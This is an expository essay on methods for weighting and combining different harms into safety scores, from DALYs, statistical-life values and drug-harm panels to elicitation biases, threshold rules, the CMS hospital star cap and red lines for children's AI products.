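Salomon and colleagues deliberately measured health instead of welfare. Two people with the same loss of health may suffer very different losses of welfare if only one of them has insurance, so the researchers expected judgements about health to vary less from place to place. They also thought this choice might help explain why their surveys agreed so well. This is reasonable for comparing the health of populations. But a safety rater probably wants to know how much worse a harm makes somebody's life, and a measure of health alone doesn't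 capture that, even if people agree on it more. Nord suggested that a measure of disease burden could instead reflect personal welfare or society's priorities, and whoever builds the measure has to choose between these.

The method partly answers the objection about rankings because it uses the share of people who choose each state, which contains more information than a ranking. Two states are probably similar if people are evenly split between them and far apart if nearly everyone agrees. However, people may also be split because the descriptions are vague, and the model would still place the states close together.

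The weights depended heavily on how the health states were described. Several critics had questioned the descriptions, including Nord, as well as Voigt and King in *Disability weights in the global burden of disease 2010 study* (2014). Voigt and King also remained concerned about using DALYs to set priorities. For the 2015 update, Salomon and colleagues tested new descriptions of 30 health states. Mentioning that deaf people can have trouble communicating and relating to others raised the weight for complete hearing loss from 0.033 to 0.215. Mentioning incontinence raised the weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck from 0.047 to 0.296. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, which used its own survey and analysis, reported a weight of 0.669 for complete hearing loss.

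The revisions also fixed some odd results. In the 2012 weights, losing both arms and receiving treatment counted as a smaller loss of health (0.044) than losing one arm (0.130). After the descriptions changed, losing both arms counted for about three times as much as losing one, with treatment in both cases.

Salomon and colleagues would like to improve the descriptions by basing them on data from representative samples of people who live with each condition. Such data could show how many deaf people feel isolated, but a short description must still leave something out. It is also partly an ethical question whether isolation belongs in the weight for deafness at all or counts as a failing of the society around the deaf person.

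Changes in method can reverse which of two harms counts for more. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* lists weights from both the 1990 and 2010 GBD studies. A day of poisoning counted about five times as much as a day of severe diarrhoea in the 1990 weights, but less than two thirds as much in the 2010 weights.

### Decisions built into the DALY

In *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, Schroeder finds at least eight value choices in different versions of the DALY. Schroeder counts a feature as a value choice only if the DALY's designers adopted it for ethical or social reasons.

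Age weights are the clearest case. In the 1990 GBD study, the weight given to a healthy year of life rose from zero at birth to a peak at age 25 and then declined. The designers argued that the well-being of some age groups does more to help society flourish. Early versions also applied a discount rate, usually 3 per cent a year, so that health lost in the future counted for less than health lost now. One reason was a fear that, without discounting, the present generation might have to make excessive sacrifices for later ones.

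In the chatbot example, a discount rate of 3 per cent would reduce the death's weight from 50 DALYs to about 26, because most of the lost years lie far in the future. The 1,000 cases of mild anxiety would still come to nearly 30 DALYs, so they would now outweigh the death.

The 2010 study dropped both age weights and discounting because its designers now wanted the DALY to measure only health. They had changed their minds about the measure's purpose, rather than discovered that young adults' health matters less than they had thought or that the future matters more.

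Voigt and King note that the study also stopped using a longer life expectancy for women than for men. One reason was factual, that the gap between the sexes was narrowing. The designers also argued that society should not have lower aspirations for men's health than for women's.

Other choices remain in the current method or have changed between versions:

- *How many years a death costs.* A 40-year-old woman in Kigali could expect to live fewer years than one in Paris. Counting the years each would actually have lived would make the death in Kigali a smaller loss. The designers thought this unfair and used the same life expectancy everywhere.
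- *How to combine conditions.* If somebody has two conditions with weights of 0.2, adding them gives 0.4. The 2010 study treated the second condition as removing a fifth of the health that remained, which gives 0.36. The 1990 study had added the weights, because its designers thought it unfair to count a new disability for less in someone who already had one.
- *How to group causes.* Lung cancer ranked 22nd among causes of lost health in the 2010 study. If the designers had grouped all cancers together, cancer would have ranked first.

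Schroeder distinguishes the values built into a measure from the values implied by how people use it. Someone who chooses a flat by floor area alone treats a square foot of cupboard as being as good as a square foot of kitchen, but someone who only measures the area does not. Similarly, the DALY might be a neutral measure of health, but a rater who ranks chatbots by DALYs treats every lost year of healthy life as equally important, whoever loses it.

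### Putting a price on risk

Money can be used to measure losses such as those from fraud, which DALYs exclude unless the fraud damages the victim's health. To include deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life, the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. It does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

Some estimates come from wages. Economists compare jobs that are similar except for their risk of death, and calculate how much extra pay workers receive for the more dangerous ones. Other estimates come from surveys in which people say how much they would pay for a safer product. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $500 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $5 million for one fewer death on average, and that amount is the value of a statistical life. With this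 invented figure, one death counts the same as 2,500 frauds that each cost the victim $2,000.

Money and DALYs can give different relative weights even to two deaths. If one person dies 50 years early and another dies 10 years early, the first death accounts for five times as many DALYs. With a single value of a statistical life, both deaths count as $5 million. A rater has to decide whether to count deaths or years of life lost.

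How much people will pay also depends on their income. Someone on a low income may value life as much as anyone else but have little to spend on safety. If poorer people would pay $100 for the reduction in risk and richer people would pay $1,000, the implied values of a life are $1 million and $10 million. A score that used both figures would give one rich person's death the same weight as the deaths of ten poor people.

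Government agencies commonly avoid this by applying one average figure to everyone in the country. This is a decision about fairness, and it makes the figure a less accurate estimate of what each group would pay. It also does not adjust financial losses for the victim's wealth, so $2,000 stolen from a poor person still counts the same as $2,000 stolen from a rich one. A rater could give more weight to poorer victims' losses, but would have to choose how much more. For a chatbot with users in many countries, the rater would also have to choose between one world figure and national figures that differ with income.

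### Harms that health and money miss

If a chatbot leaks someone's medical history and the person never finds out, the leak may cause no loss of healthy life or money. In the earlier comparison of Systems A and B, 2,000 leaks equalled one dangerous self-harm reply only because the calculation counted just the anxiety that leaks cause and gave the loss of privacy itself a weight of zero. Researchers could survey people about what they would pay to keep their records private, but the answers would again depend on income, and on how well people understood what a stranger could do with the records.

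Discrimination can disappear from the total. Suppose an AI system turns down loan applicants from one ethnic group and lends the same amount to equally reliable applicants from another. In money, the first group's losses and the second group's gains roughly cancel out. A total in DALYs would include any resulting illness among the rejected applicants, but not the unequal treatment.

Damage to public trust is harder still to convert, because it often has no identifiable victim. If fake videos lead voters to doubt real ones, the effects may be spread over millions of people and many years. Researchers could count some of the consequences, such as illness among people who stop believing medical advice. But many people would think that something had gone wrong even if nobody fell ill or lost money. (Some philosophers go further and deny that harms like these can have a price at all.)

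### Severity ladders

A severity ladder can include such harms because it only requires placing each incident on an ordered scale of how bad it was. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 harm categories, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". A language model assigns the levels based on reports from the public AI Incident Database. The tracker rates single incidents, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation and, presumably, much of the damage to public trust.

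Every category has the same five labels, but whether a catastrophic loss of privacy is as bad as a catastrophic physical injury depends on how the designers of a ladder define its levels. If "catastrophic" means the worst that is likely to happen within each category, the labels are not comparable across categories. To make them comparable, the designers would have to decide how many leaked medical records are as bad as a death. In either case, a composite score that gives the privacy loss and the injury the same number of points sets a one-to-one exchange rate between them by definition.

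Ratings can be consistent even if this rate is wrong. The MIT AI Incident Tracker reports that its language model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings match each other. This is evidence that the model applies the levels much as people do, but not evidence about how one category compares with another.

The distance between levels is also a choice, since different scales can preserve the same order. If a rater gives the five levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, one catastrophic incident counts as much as four incidents at the level just above negligible. If the points are 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, it counts as much as a thousand.

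Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, try to avoid this choice by using only the order of severity. They analysed 816 expert annotations of AI incidents across nine harm categories and nine affected groups. Unusually, they attach severity to the groups instead of the harms. Their illustrative order ranks harm to each group from least to most severe, with artists and content creators first, workers fifth, government eighth and the general public ninth.

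To score a harm category, they plot a curve that starts with the lowest-ranked group. The horizontal axis shows the cumulative share of the category's annotations, and the vertical axis shows the group's rank divided by nine. The score is the area under the curve. With straight lines between the points, this area equals

score = (average rank − 0.5) / 9

Political and economic harms score highest, at 0.85, which means that the average rank of the people affected is about 8. Physical harms score 0.73, and financial and business harms score lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention, political harms because they erode public trust.

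They say the method does not depend on the distances between severity levels. Users don't have to supply any distances, but averaging the ranks treats every step as equal. A harm that affects only workers and a harm that falls half on artists and half on the general public both have an average rank of 5, so both score 0.5. Anyone who thinks harm to the general public is a hundred times as bad as harm to artists would consider the second harm much worse.

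The score also does not account for how badly each person was hurt or how many incidents there were. A worker's death has a rank of 5, while a misleading post that mildly confuses the general public has a rank of 9.

Vei and colleagues tested small changes to the order of the groups by randomly swapping neighbouring groups up to five times. The ranking of harm categories hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. But when they allowed any order, the score for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Those harms come first largely because the general public and government are at the top of the list, and incident reports cannot show that those groups belong there.

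## Asking people how much each harm matters

A rater who does not want to decide alone how much each harm should count can ask other people. Asking them to rate each harm's importance on a scale of 1 to 10 produces importance weights, which do not work as exchange rates. Decision analysts have developed better questions, and psychologists have tested how much the answers depend on how the analyst asks.

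### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, people judge how much it matters to move each harm from its worst result to its best. Suppose a school authority asks a panel to compare Systems A, B and C.

1. The analyst describes an imaginary system with the worst result in every category: 200 dangerous self-harm replies, 500 privacy leaks and 40 weapons failures per 10,000 conversations.
2. The analyst asks which single category the panel would most like to move to its best result. The panel chooses to cut weapons failures from 40 to 20, and this swing gets 100 points.
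3. The panel compares the other swings with that one. Cutting self-harm replies from 200 to 100 seems 80 per cent as valuable, so it gets 80 points. Cutting leaks from 500 to 100 gets 40.
4. The analyst divides each number by the total of 220, which gives weights of 0.45 for weapons, 0.36 for self-harm and 0.18 for privacy.
5. The analyst multiplies each system's normalised harm scores by the weights and adds the results.

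| Harm scores (0 is best, 1 is worst) | Self-harm | Privacy | Weapons | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| System B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| System C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

System B is the safest by a wide margin. System A would overtake it only if the panel gave privacy more than 180 points, more than the other two swings combined.

A careful analyst then converts the points into exchange rates between harms. The panel gave 100 points for 20 fewer weapons failures, or 5 points each, and 40 points for 400 fewer leaks, or 0.1 points each. One weapons failure therefore counts as much as 50 leaks, and by the same arithmetic one dangerous self-harm reply counts as much as 8 leaks. If the panel members find either figure absurd, they can change their points.

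### Pairs of harms and pairs of products

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare two criteria at a time. They say how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a panel rates weapons as twice as important as self-harm and three times as important as privacy, and self-harm as twice as important as privacy. These answers conflict slightly, because the first and third imply that weapons is four times as important as privacy. The method calculates the weights that best fit the answers, here 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, and measures how inconsistent the answers were.

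In the original version, people also compare the options in pairs, and each option receives a share of every criterion. These shares depend on how many options there are, which has led to a long dispute. Suppose the three systems' shares of each harm are proportional to their failures, and the weights are 0.36 for privacy and 0.32 each for self-harm and weapons. System A's total share of the harm is 0.317 and System B's is 0.335, so A ranks as safer. If an exact copy of System B is then added, the shares become 0.254 for A and 0.241 for B, and B ranks as safer. Critics regard such reversals as a fatal flaw. Defenders reply that an option's value can reasonably depend on what else is available, as a stamp's value depends on its rarity. They also offer a variant that divides each score by the best score instead of the total, which stops copies from changing the order.

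Neither reply helps with the question about importance. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) note in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* that weights mean different things in different methods, so analysts have to ask the question that suits the method. Someone could answer "How many times more important is weapons than privacy?" without knowing about the 20 failures or the 400 leaks, because the question includes neither number.

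In a discrete-choice survey, nobody states a weight at all. Respondents see two or more imaginary products, each with its own level of every harm, and pick the one they would rather use. A statistical model then finds the weights that best predict the choices. If one extra weapons failure puts people off a product as much as 25 extra leaks do, the exchange rate is 25. (The disability-weight surveys also used paired choices, but asked only who was healthier.)

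The survey shows people the actual quantities, which is an advantage over questions about importance, but its designers still choose which harms to list and which levels to show. These surveys belong to a family of market-research methods called conjoint analysis, in which an attribute tends to get more weight if the researchers describe it at more levels. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* suggests that this effect and the splitting bias may have the same origins.

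### The British ranking of drugs

The best-known attempt to apply swing weighting to unlike harms concerns drugs. In 2007 the psychopharmacologist David Nutt and three co-authors published a ranking of drugs by a simple, unweighted average of nine harms. According to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011), Britain's Home Secretary dismissed Nutt as a government adviser in late 2009 over his views on drug harms and drug policy.

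By then the government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had begun work on a better method. Its *Consideration of the use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* sets out 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others, and explains how to weight them. Swing weights convert scores on the different criteria to a common scale. The council compares this to converting between Fahrenheit and Celsius. A rise from 0 to 100 degrees is a larger change in temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit, so the readings have to be converted before anyone can add them.

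According to the council, scientific evidence can show how much harm a drug does, but not whether drug-related crime matters more or less than drug-related deaths. That depends on who is judging and for what purpose. Someone dividing a health budget, for example, might weight the harms differently from someone drafting criminal law. The council tried the model on a few drugs but published no ranking, and called the model "illustrative rather than absolute".

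It also recognised that scoring the harms requires value judgements, even before they are weighted. A drug's own lethality is scored from the ratio of a normal dose to a lethal one. A drug gets 50 points if the lethal dose is ten times the normal dose, and 100 points if it is three times. The first 50 points cover a rise in the ratio from 0 to 0.1, and the next 50 cover a rise from 0.1 to 0.33. Toxicologists can measure the ratio, but treating those two rises as equally bad is a value judgement.

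*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes how a panel applied the model. In June 2010, members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, a new group outside government, met for one day with two invited specialists in legal highs. They agreed on 320 scores, one for each of 20 drugs on each of the 16 criteria. The most harmful drug on each criterion got 100, and zero meant no harm. A facilitator led an open discussion, and members often revised their first suggestions after hearing from colleagues.

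The panel weighted the criteria in stages. Among the four physical harms to users, members thought the biggest swing was in drug-related mortality, which covers deaths from causes such as road accidents, lung cancer and HIV. They gave it 100 points and gave drug-specific mortality, meaning the drug's own lethality, 80. After weighting the criteria within each group, the panel compared the top criteria from the different groups, and finally compared the biggest swing for users with the biggest swing for other people. At every stage, members had to judge both the size of each swing in harm and how much it mattered to them.

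Harm to users made up 46 per cent of the final weight, and harm to others made up 54 per cent. Economic cost had the largest single weight, at 12.8 per cent. Injury to others had 11.5 per cent, as much as both kinds of mortality among users combined.

Alcohol scored highest with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Cannabis scored 20, ecstasy 9 and LSD 7. Alcohol's lead came from harm to others, which contributed 46 of its points, compared with 21 for heroin and 17 for crack. On harm to users alone, crack led with 37 points, ahead of heroin with 34 and metamfetamine with 32. The overall scores correlated only 0.04 with the drugs' legal classification.

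Nutt and colleagues could check some of the scores against outside data. The panel's scores for dependence correlated at 0.95 with rates of dependence in an American survey, although the comparison covered only five drugs. Its scores for lethality correlated at 0.66 with published safety ratios for 12 substances. Nutt and colleagues had no such test for the weights, which they write "cannot be cross-validated with objective data".

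They tested how much the weights affected the ranking. Crack would take first place from alcohol only if the weight on harm to users rose from 46 per cent to nearly 70. Tobacco would come first only if the weight on drug-specific damage to health rose from about 4 per cent to more than 70. Small changes in the weights would therefore leave alcohol in first place, but they could reverse heroin's one-point lead over crack.

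### Other panels, other weights

A panel of 40 experts from 21 EU countries repeated the exercise over two days, scoring the same drugs on the same criteria. Alcohol again scored 72, while heroin scored 55 and crack 50. The correlation between the two panels' overall scores was 0.993.

This looks like strong confirmation, but the weights agreed much less than the totals did.

| Weight in per cent | British panel | European panel |
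|---|---|---|
| Economic cost | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Injury to others | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Crime | 10.2 | 2.9 |
| Harm to families | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| Drug-related mortality | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drug-specific mortality | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Environmental damage | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| All harm to users | 46 | 53 |

The European panel judged that the harm alcohol does to families mattered four times as much as the crime associated with heroin. The British panel weighted the same family harm slightly below the crime. Although the panels' relative weighting of these two harms differed by a factor of more than four, their drug rankings were nearly identical. A near-perfect correlation between rankings is therefore poor evidence that two panels share the same values.

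The panels' scores, by contrast, were nearly identical. Only 27 of the 320 differed, and the two panels gave identical scores to all 20 drugs on each of the four criteria for physical harm to users. The organisers did not brief the Europeans on the British scores beforehand, and only two of the 40 Europeans had sat on the earlier panel, so these 80 exact matches on a 100-point scale are surprising. But Nutt and Lawrence Phillips, the decision analyst on the British study, guided the Europeans through the method, and it is hard to treat the two panels as fully independent.

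An American panel ranked drugs in a different order. Broman (2026) describes a two-day meeting of 17 experts, which Phillips facilitated in July 2024. They scored 19 drugs and added two criteria, withdrawal and legal consequences. Fentanyl came first with 90, then methamphetamine with 84, crack with 83 and heroin with 82. Alcohol was fifth, though its score of 73 was almost the same as in Britain. The correlation between the American and British results was 0.87 for the drugs that both panels scored.

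This difference is partly factual, since fentanyl was not on the British list and kills many Americans, but it also comes from the panel's choice of criteria and weights. Broman accepts that data cannot provide weights and recommends asking politicians, law enforcement and people who use drugs how they would weight the harms. Three of the 17 experts had personal experience of drug use and recovery, but all three were also professionals. Broman suggests that people in more precarious circumstances might see the harms very differently.

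### What the critics said

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argue that the British ranking was flawed in both concept and method. Among their objections is that the panel made a value judgment when it gave drug-specific mortality 80 per cent of the weight of drug-related mortality. It was judging how much the deaths mattered, not reporting how many there were. The public, they argue, has no reason to leave that judgment to scientists unless the scientists' values resemble its own.

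A standard answer to the complaint that such scores add apples to oranges, given by Phillips (2017), is that the scores compare how much each contributes to somebody's objectives. That describes the arithmetic fairly but leaves open whose objectives they are, which is what Caulkins and colleagues were asking.

The critics' most damaging technical point is that the score mixes two kinds of quantity. The British panel judged harm to users mostly per person, but harm to others mostly as a total for the country. Tobacco scored 26 overall and the sedative GHB scored 19. The scores were this close because the panel thought the two drugs about equally harmful to each user, though Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. Few people would conclude that tobacco does only a third more harm to society than GHB, so comparing the scores measures neither the relative risk to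 a user nor the relative harm to the country.

According to Broman, Phillips told participants in the later American study that earlier panels had considered both the harm to each user and the number of users. Nutt and colleagues, however, say that the user criteria show "the extent of individual harm" and that mainly the criteria for harm to others reflect the number of users. Since the organisers' accounts differ, the members of the 2010 panel may not all have answered the same question when they set their weights.

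Caulkins and colleagues also doubt that the harms can be added. They point out that a substance that causes dependence but no other harm would be like water, and nobody would worry about it. A poison that nobody wants to take is also of little concern, but a drug that is both harmful and hard to give up is much worse than the sum of the two. In the British model, the harmless but addictive substance would get 5.7 points, about as many as magic mushrooms, because dependence has a weight of 5.7 per cent regardless of the other scores. The government's advisers had required the criteria to be independent of each other and said that they were, but this example suggests they are not.

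Other objections concern what a ranking is for. Much of the harm from illegal drugs, such as the cost of prisons, depends on the law as well as the drug. The useful comparison is between cocaine under one policy and cocaine under another, which a ranking of substances does not provide. Caulkins and colleagues would instead publish a table with a row for each drug under each policy and a column for each kind of harm.

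Nutt replied that the ranking was imperfect but "good enough to be useful", and pointed out that governments already place each drug on a single scale when they classify it. Medical Xpress reports support from two Canadian researchers, Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, who thought refining the scores mattered less than getting governments to pay attention to any evidence at all. Caulkins and colleagues answered that if the public has trouble with several dimensions, researchers should try to overcome that difficulty.

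Nutt's point about classification is a reason to state the weights openly, but it would support a different panel's weights equally well. A government that sorts drugs into classes is weighting their harms whether or not it admits it, and publishing the weights at least lets people dispute them.

### How the question changes the answer

Experiments have found that weights depend on the procedure in several ways. One is that people pay too little attention to the range of each harm. For example, if System D joins the comparison, the ranges for self-harm and weapons grow tenfold. To keep the same exchange rates, the school authority's panel would have to cut privacy from 40 points to 4, with weapons still at 100 and self-harm at 80. If the panel leaves the points unchanged, System A beats System B by 0.08 to 0.18. If it makes only a third of that change, privacy gets 28 points and System A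 still beats System B.

*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested two ways of eliciting weights in experiments. With both, people adjusted their weights too little when an attribute's range changed. On an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment, the average was 0.34 and the results ran from 0.17 to 0.75. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the index ran from 0.12 to 0.78.

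Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants, then changed the set of options. The students hardly changed their weights, perhaps because they already had a plausible range in mind and reasonably saw no need to abandon it for a few odd options. If so, it would make sense to ask people about the range they naturally imagine. But *The Effect of Attribute Ranges* tested weights based on such an intuitive range and found them no better than the others.

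The splitting bias affects weights even when the range stays fixed. Weber and colleagues asked people to weight three objectives, which were divided into a total of three to six attributes. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred weights from people's judgements of whole options.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* tested employees of an electric utility, who might really have to make such choices. Each employee weighted the environmental and economic effects of plans for expanding the power system twice, once with the effects in a plain list and once with them grouped under headings. The two sets of weights differed in a way consistent with people starting from equal weights.

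The British drug panel also weighted its criteria group by group. It gave identical weights to the three psychological harms to users, and did the same for the two social harms to users. The members may have thought the harms in each group equally serious, or they may have started with equal weights and seen no strong reason to change them.

In the trade-off method, the analyst asks people to adjust one option until it is as bad as another. For example, suppose one system has 40 weapons failures and 100 leaks, and another has 36 weapons failures. The respondent says how many leaks would make the second system as bad as the first. An answer of 300 means that one weapons failure is as bad as 50 leaks, since 200 more leaks offset four fewer weapons failures. Decision analysts often prefer this method because it asks for the exchange rate directly, but the analyst has to pick one attribute as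 the reference for all comparisons.

Sun and colleagues gave 336 people a choice between apartments with three attributes and varied which attribute was the reference. They predicted that using the most important attribute as the reference would raise the weights of the most and least important attributes and lower the weight of the middle one, and that using the least important would do the reverse. The choice of reference significantly affected the weights. Using both references reduced the bias.

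Even the normalised scores can depend on how the question is asked. To find out how bad each level of a harm is, analysts often ask people which level is halfway in badness between the best and the worst, and suggest a starting figure. In an experiment with 320 people, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, found that answers could move towards this figure, changing the overall value of the options. Removing the starting figure reduced the effect, as did adding a second one from the opposite direction.

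### Is elicitation a form of measurement?

*Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (1993), a review of such experiments, compares judging weights to other measurement tasks, in which many factors can also affect the result. On this view, people already have preferences about privacy and self-harm, and a badly designed question distorts the measurement of them, as a badly placed thermometer distorts a temperature reading. Researchers should therefore find the biases and correct for them.

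On the rival view, people often have no exact preference to measure. Few have asked themselves how many privacy leaks are as bad as one instance of help with a weapon. When an analyst asks, people work out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question brings easily to mind. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) take this position, citing the psychologist Paul Slovic, and describe preferences as partly constructed during the questioning.

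We cannot decide between these views from biases alone, because people also give biased answers when a correct answer exists. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which the true weights were known. Participants used either swing weighting, which starts from the most important attribute, or a similar method that starts from the least important. With both methods, they gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones.

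Correcting a bias is much harder when no correct answer is known. If someone's exchange rate is 50 leaks when the analyst starts from weapons and 20 when the analyst starts from privacy, researchers can show that the two answers conflict, but not that the person really thinks 35. They can only prefer procedures that give more consistent answers, and a procedure might do that by pushing everyone's answers in the same direction.

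The evidence seems to fit a mixture of the two views. People often have firm opinions about which of two harms is worse before anyone asks, but their opinions about exactly how much worse are less firm. That would explain why people's answers in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* mostly reflected how they ranked the attributes. However, the same experiment suggests that rearranging the attributes can sometimes change that ranking too.

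A method that leads people to construct their preferences is not necessarily flawed. Rogeberg, Bergsvik and colleagues, in *A new approach to formulating and appraising drug policy*, argue that opinion surveys on drug policy mostly collect quick answers that ignore some of the options and avoid trade-offs. They think a structured workshop can help participants form "well-constructed preferences" that participants can explain and defend. On this view, the panel's discussion is meant to change minds, so it would be odd to criticise it for not recording members' initial views.

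Their own workshop offers a rare check on whether such preferences last. A panel of experts rated four ways of regulating alcohol in September 2015 and again in January 2016, without referring to the earlier scores.

| Preference for each alcohol policy (0–100) | September 2015 | January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| State control | 77 | 76 |
| Decriminalisation | 55 | 51 |
| Absolute prohibition | 40 | 41 |
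| Free market | 35 | 43 |

The scores are close even though the panel revised its criteria and policy definitions between the two meetings. But the two lowest options changed places, so even a careful panel may not reliably rank options that are only a few points apart. The same facilitators also ran both meetings. A stronger test would give two similar groups of people the same facts and have a different team facilitate each group.

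Rogeberg and colleagues found that state control remained the top-ranked policy for alcohol under most changes of weight. Absolute prohibition would rank first if the weight on health rose from 28 to 80 per cent. Somebody who cares about little except health could sincerely and consistently choose that weight, and no improvement in the method would prove them wrong.

The school authority could face the same situation even if its method measured people's values perfectly. Suppose it also asks a group of privacy campaigners, who give the privacy swing 200 points but agree with the first panel about weapons and self-harm. Privacy then has a weight of 0.53, and System A is the safest, with a risk score of 0.47 compared with 0.53 for System B. Averaging the two sets of weights makes System B the safest again. The authority would know exactly what both groups value, but would still have to decide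 whether campaigners, parents or pupils should have a say, and whether to choose the pupils' chatbot using an average that one group rejects.

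## Rules that stop one harm being offset by another

Whichever group's weights the school authority adopts, a weighted sum limits how much any one harm can raise the total. If scores run from 0 to 1 and weapons-related help has a weight of 0.2, the worst record on weapons adds only 0.2 to a system's total. Good results on other harms can offset that. This is how a healthcare agent could offer a suicidal patient no crisis resources and still score well on PatientAgentBench.

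The US hospital ratings also allow this kind of offsetting. They give safety, mortality, readmission and patient experience equal weights on standardised scales, so a hospital that scores two standard deviations below average on safety can make up for it by scoring two thirds of a standard deviation above average on each of the other three.

Non-compensatory rules restrict which results can make up for which. Raising the weight on a grave harm instead affects the whole scale, so it magnifies the gap between a good safety record and an excellent one as much as the gap between a bad record and a terrible one.

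### Minimum thresholds

A rater can reject any option that exceeds a set limit on any harm, then rank the rest. This requires a limit for each harm but no exchange rates between harms. Suppose the school authority rejects any system with more than 35 weapons failures or more than 400 privacy leaks per 10,000 conversations. System A exceeds the weapons limit and System B exceeds the privacy limit, so only System C remains.

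No set of weights could have produced that choice, because an even mix of A and B does better than C on every harm. A critic of thresholds could argue that if the authority gave A to half its pupils and B to the other half, it would expect fewer failures of every kind than if everyone used C. A defender of thresholds can reply that every pupil would then use a system that breaks one of the limits. They disagree about whether the limits are meant to protect each pupil or only to keep down total harm.

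Thresholds can also fail to select one system. The authority would reject all three systems if the limit were 30 weapons failures instead of 35. With limits of 40 weapons failures and 500 leaks, it would accept all three and need another rule to choose among them.

### The hospital safety cap

A cap keeps an option in the ranking but limits its grade. CMS's *Summary of Technical Expert Panel (TEP)* (2023) reports that 20 of the 748 hospitals in the lowest quarter on safety had five stars in July 2023, which is why the agency wanted a cap. The Yale centre that maintains the ratings asked the panel about three remedies: raising safety's weight from 22 to 30 per cent, capping low-safety hospitals at four stars, or taking one star from each low-safety hospital.

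| Change | Data | Low-safety hospitals with five stars afterwards | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety weight of 30 per cent | July 2023, 3,076 hospitals | 3 | 233 down, 213 up |
| Four-star cap | 2024, 2,847 hospitals | 0 | 14 down |
| One-star reduction | 2024, 2,847 hospitals | 0 | 459 down |

The larger weight would have changed 446 ratings and still left three hospitals with low safety scores at five stars. Many panel members disliked reducing the other weights, particularly if safety then counted for more than mortality, and the new weights seemed arbitrary to many. A few preferred reweighting because it would also reward hospitals with excellent safety records. Others objected that a cap or reduction would punish a hospital twice, since poor safety had already lowered its score. Members who expressed a preference leaned slightly towards a cap or reduction, but the panel reached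 no consensus.

In 2024, CMS asked the public about the larger weight, the one-star reduction, and a combination of the larger weight with a four-star cap, according to the *CY 2025 OPPS ASC Proposed Rule Summary* (2024) from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. CMS then kept the existing weights. Its final rule set a four-star cap for 2026 and replaces it with a one-star reduction from 2027, according to HFMA's *CY 2026 OPPS ASC Final Rule Summary* (2025). Both apply only to hospitals that report at least three safety measures, and no hospital can fall below one star. The cap affected 15 of 3,203 hospitals in the 2026 ratings, according to the Hospital IQR Program.

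CMS said that the change was consistent with other federal efforts on patient safety. Some commenters wanted a stricter rule, such as a maximum of two stars, but CMS replied that the other groups of measures still provide information about quality and that its policy was well balanced. CMS probably dropped the larger weight for safety because, as the Yale centre had noted in 2023, it did not remove every low-safety hospital from the top grade and it reduced the influence of the other measures.

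The cap and the reduction serve different goals. The Yale team told the panel that its narrower goal was to avoid giving a "stamp of approval" to a hospital with poor safety results, which a cap can do. Its broader goal was to make safety matter more throughout the ratings. The reduction does this by also lowering the ratings of hospitals with two, three or four stars, so it affects about 33 times as many hospitals as the cap. Both rules still allow some offsetting. A hospital in the lowest quarter on safety can get four stars if it does very well on everything else, and so rank above a three-star hospital with an excellent safety record.

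CMS had asked the Yale team to prioritise safety, although nothing in the data set it apart from the other groups of measures. When a panel member asked about those groups, the team said it had found about as many five-star hospitals in the lowest quarter for mortality as in the lowest quarter for safety. AAMC (2025) urged CMS to balance safety against mortality and patient experience, but the final rule does not cap the star ratings of hospitals with high death rates.

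### Red lines for children's AI products

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes a less mechanical rule. The organisation, which reviews media and technology for families, rates AI products on eight principles, including fairness and responsible use of data. Each rating is one of five levels of risk, from Minimal to Unacceptable. It also tests products against "Red Lines", which are harms that can do extreme and often irreversible damage to a child:

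- helping with suicide or self-harm
- helping with the sexual exploitation of minors
- helping children get or use dangerous substances
- reinforcing beliefs that reflect an impaired sense of reality
- helping with disordered eating

Each test plan sets its own thresholds. A product must currently detect at least 95 per cent of clear crisis disclosures, messages in which a young person plainly reveals that they are in danger.

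Reviewers base the overall rating on how severe each documented harm is and how likely it is to occur. They don't average the eight principles, because an average would let strengths elsewhere offset failures in matters of life and death. A severe harm counts as High risk even if it is unlikely, and as Unacceptable if it is any more likely. A negligible harm never counts as more than Low. When a severe harm occurs at "meaningful frequency", it drives the overall rating however well the product does on everything else.

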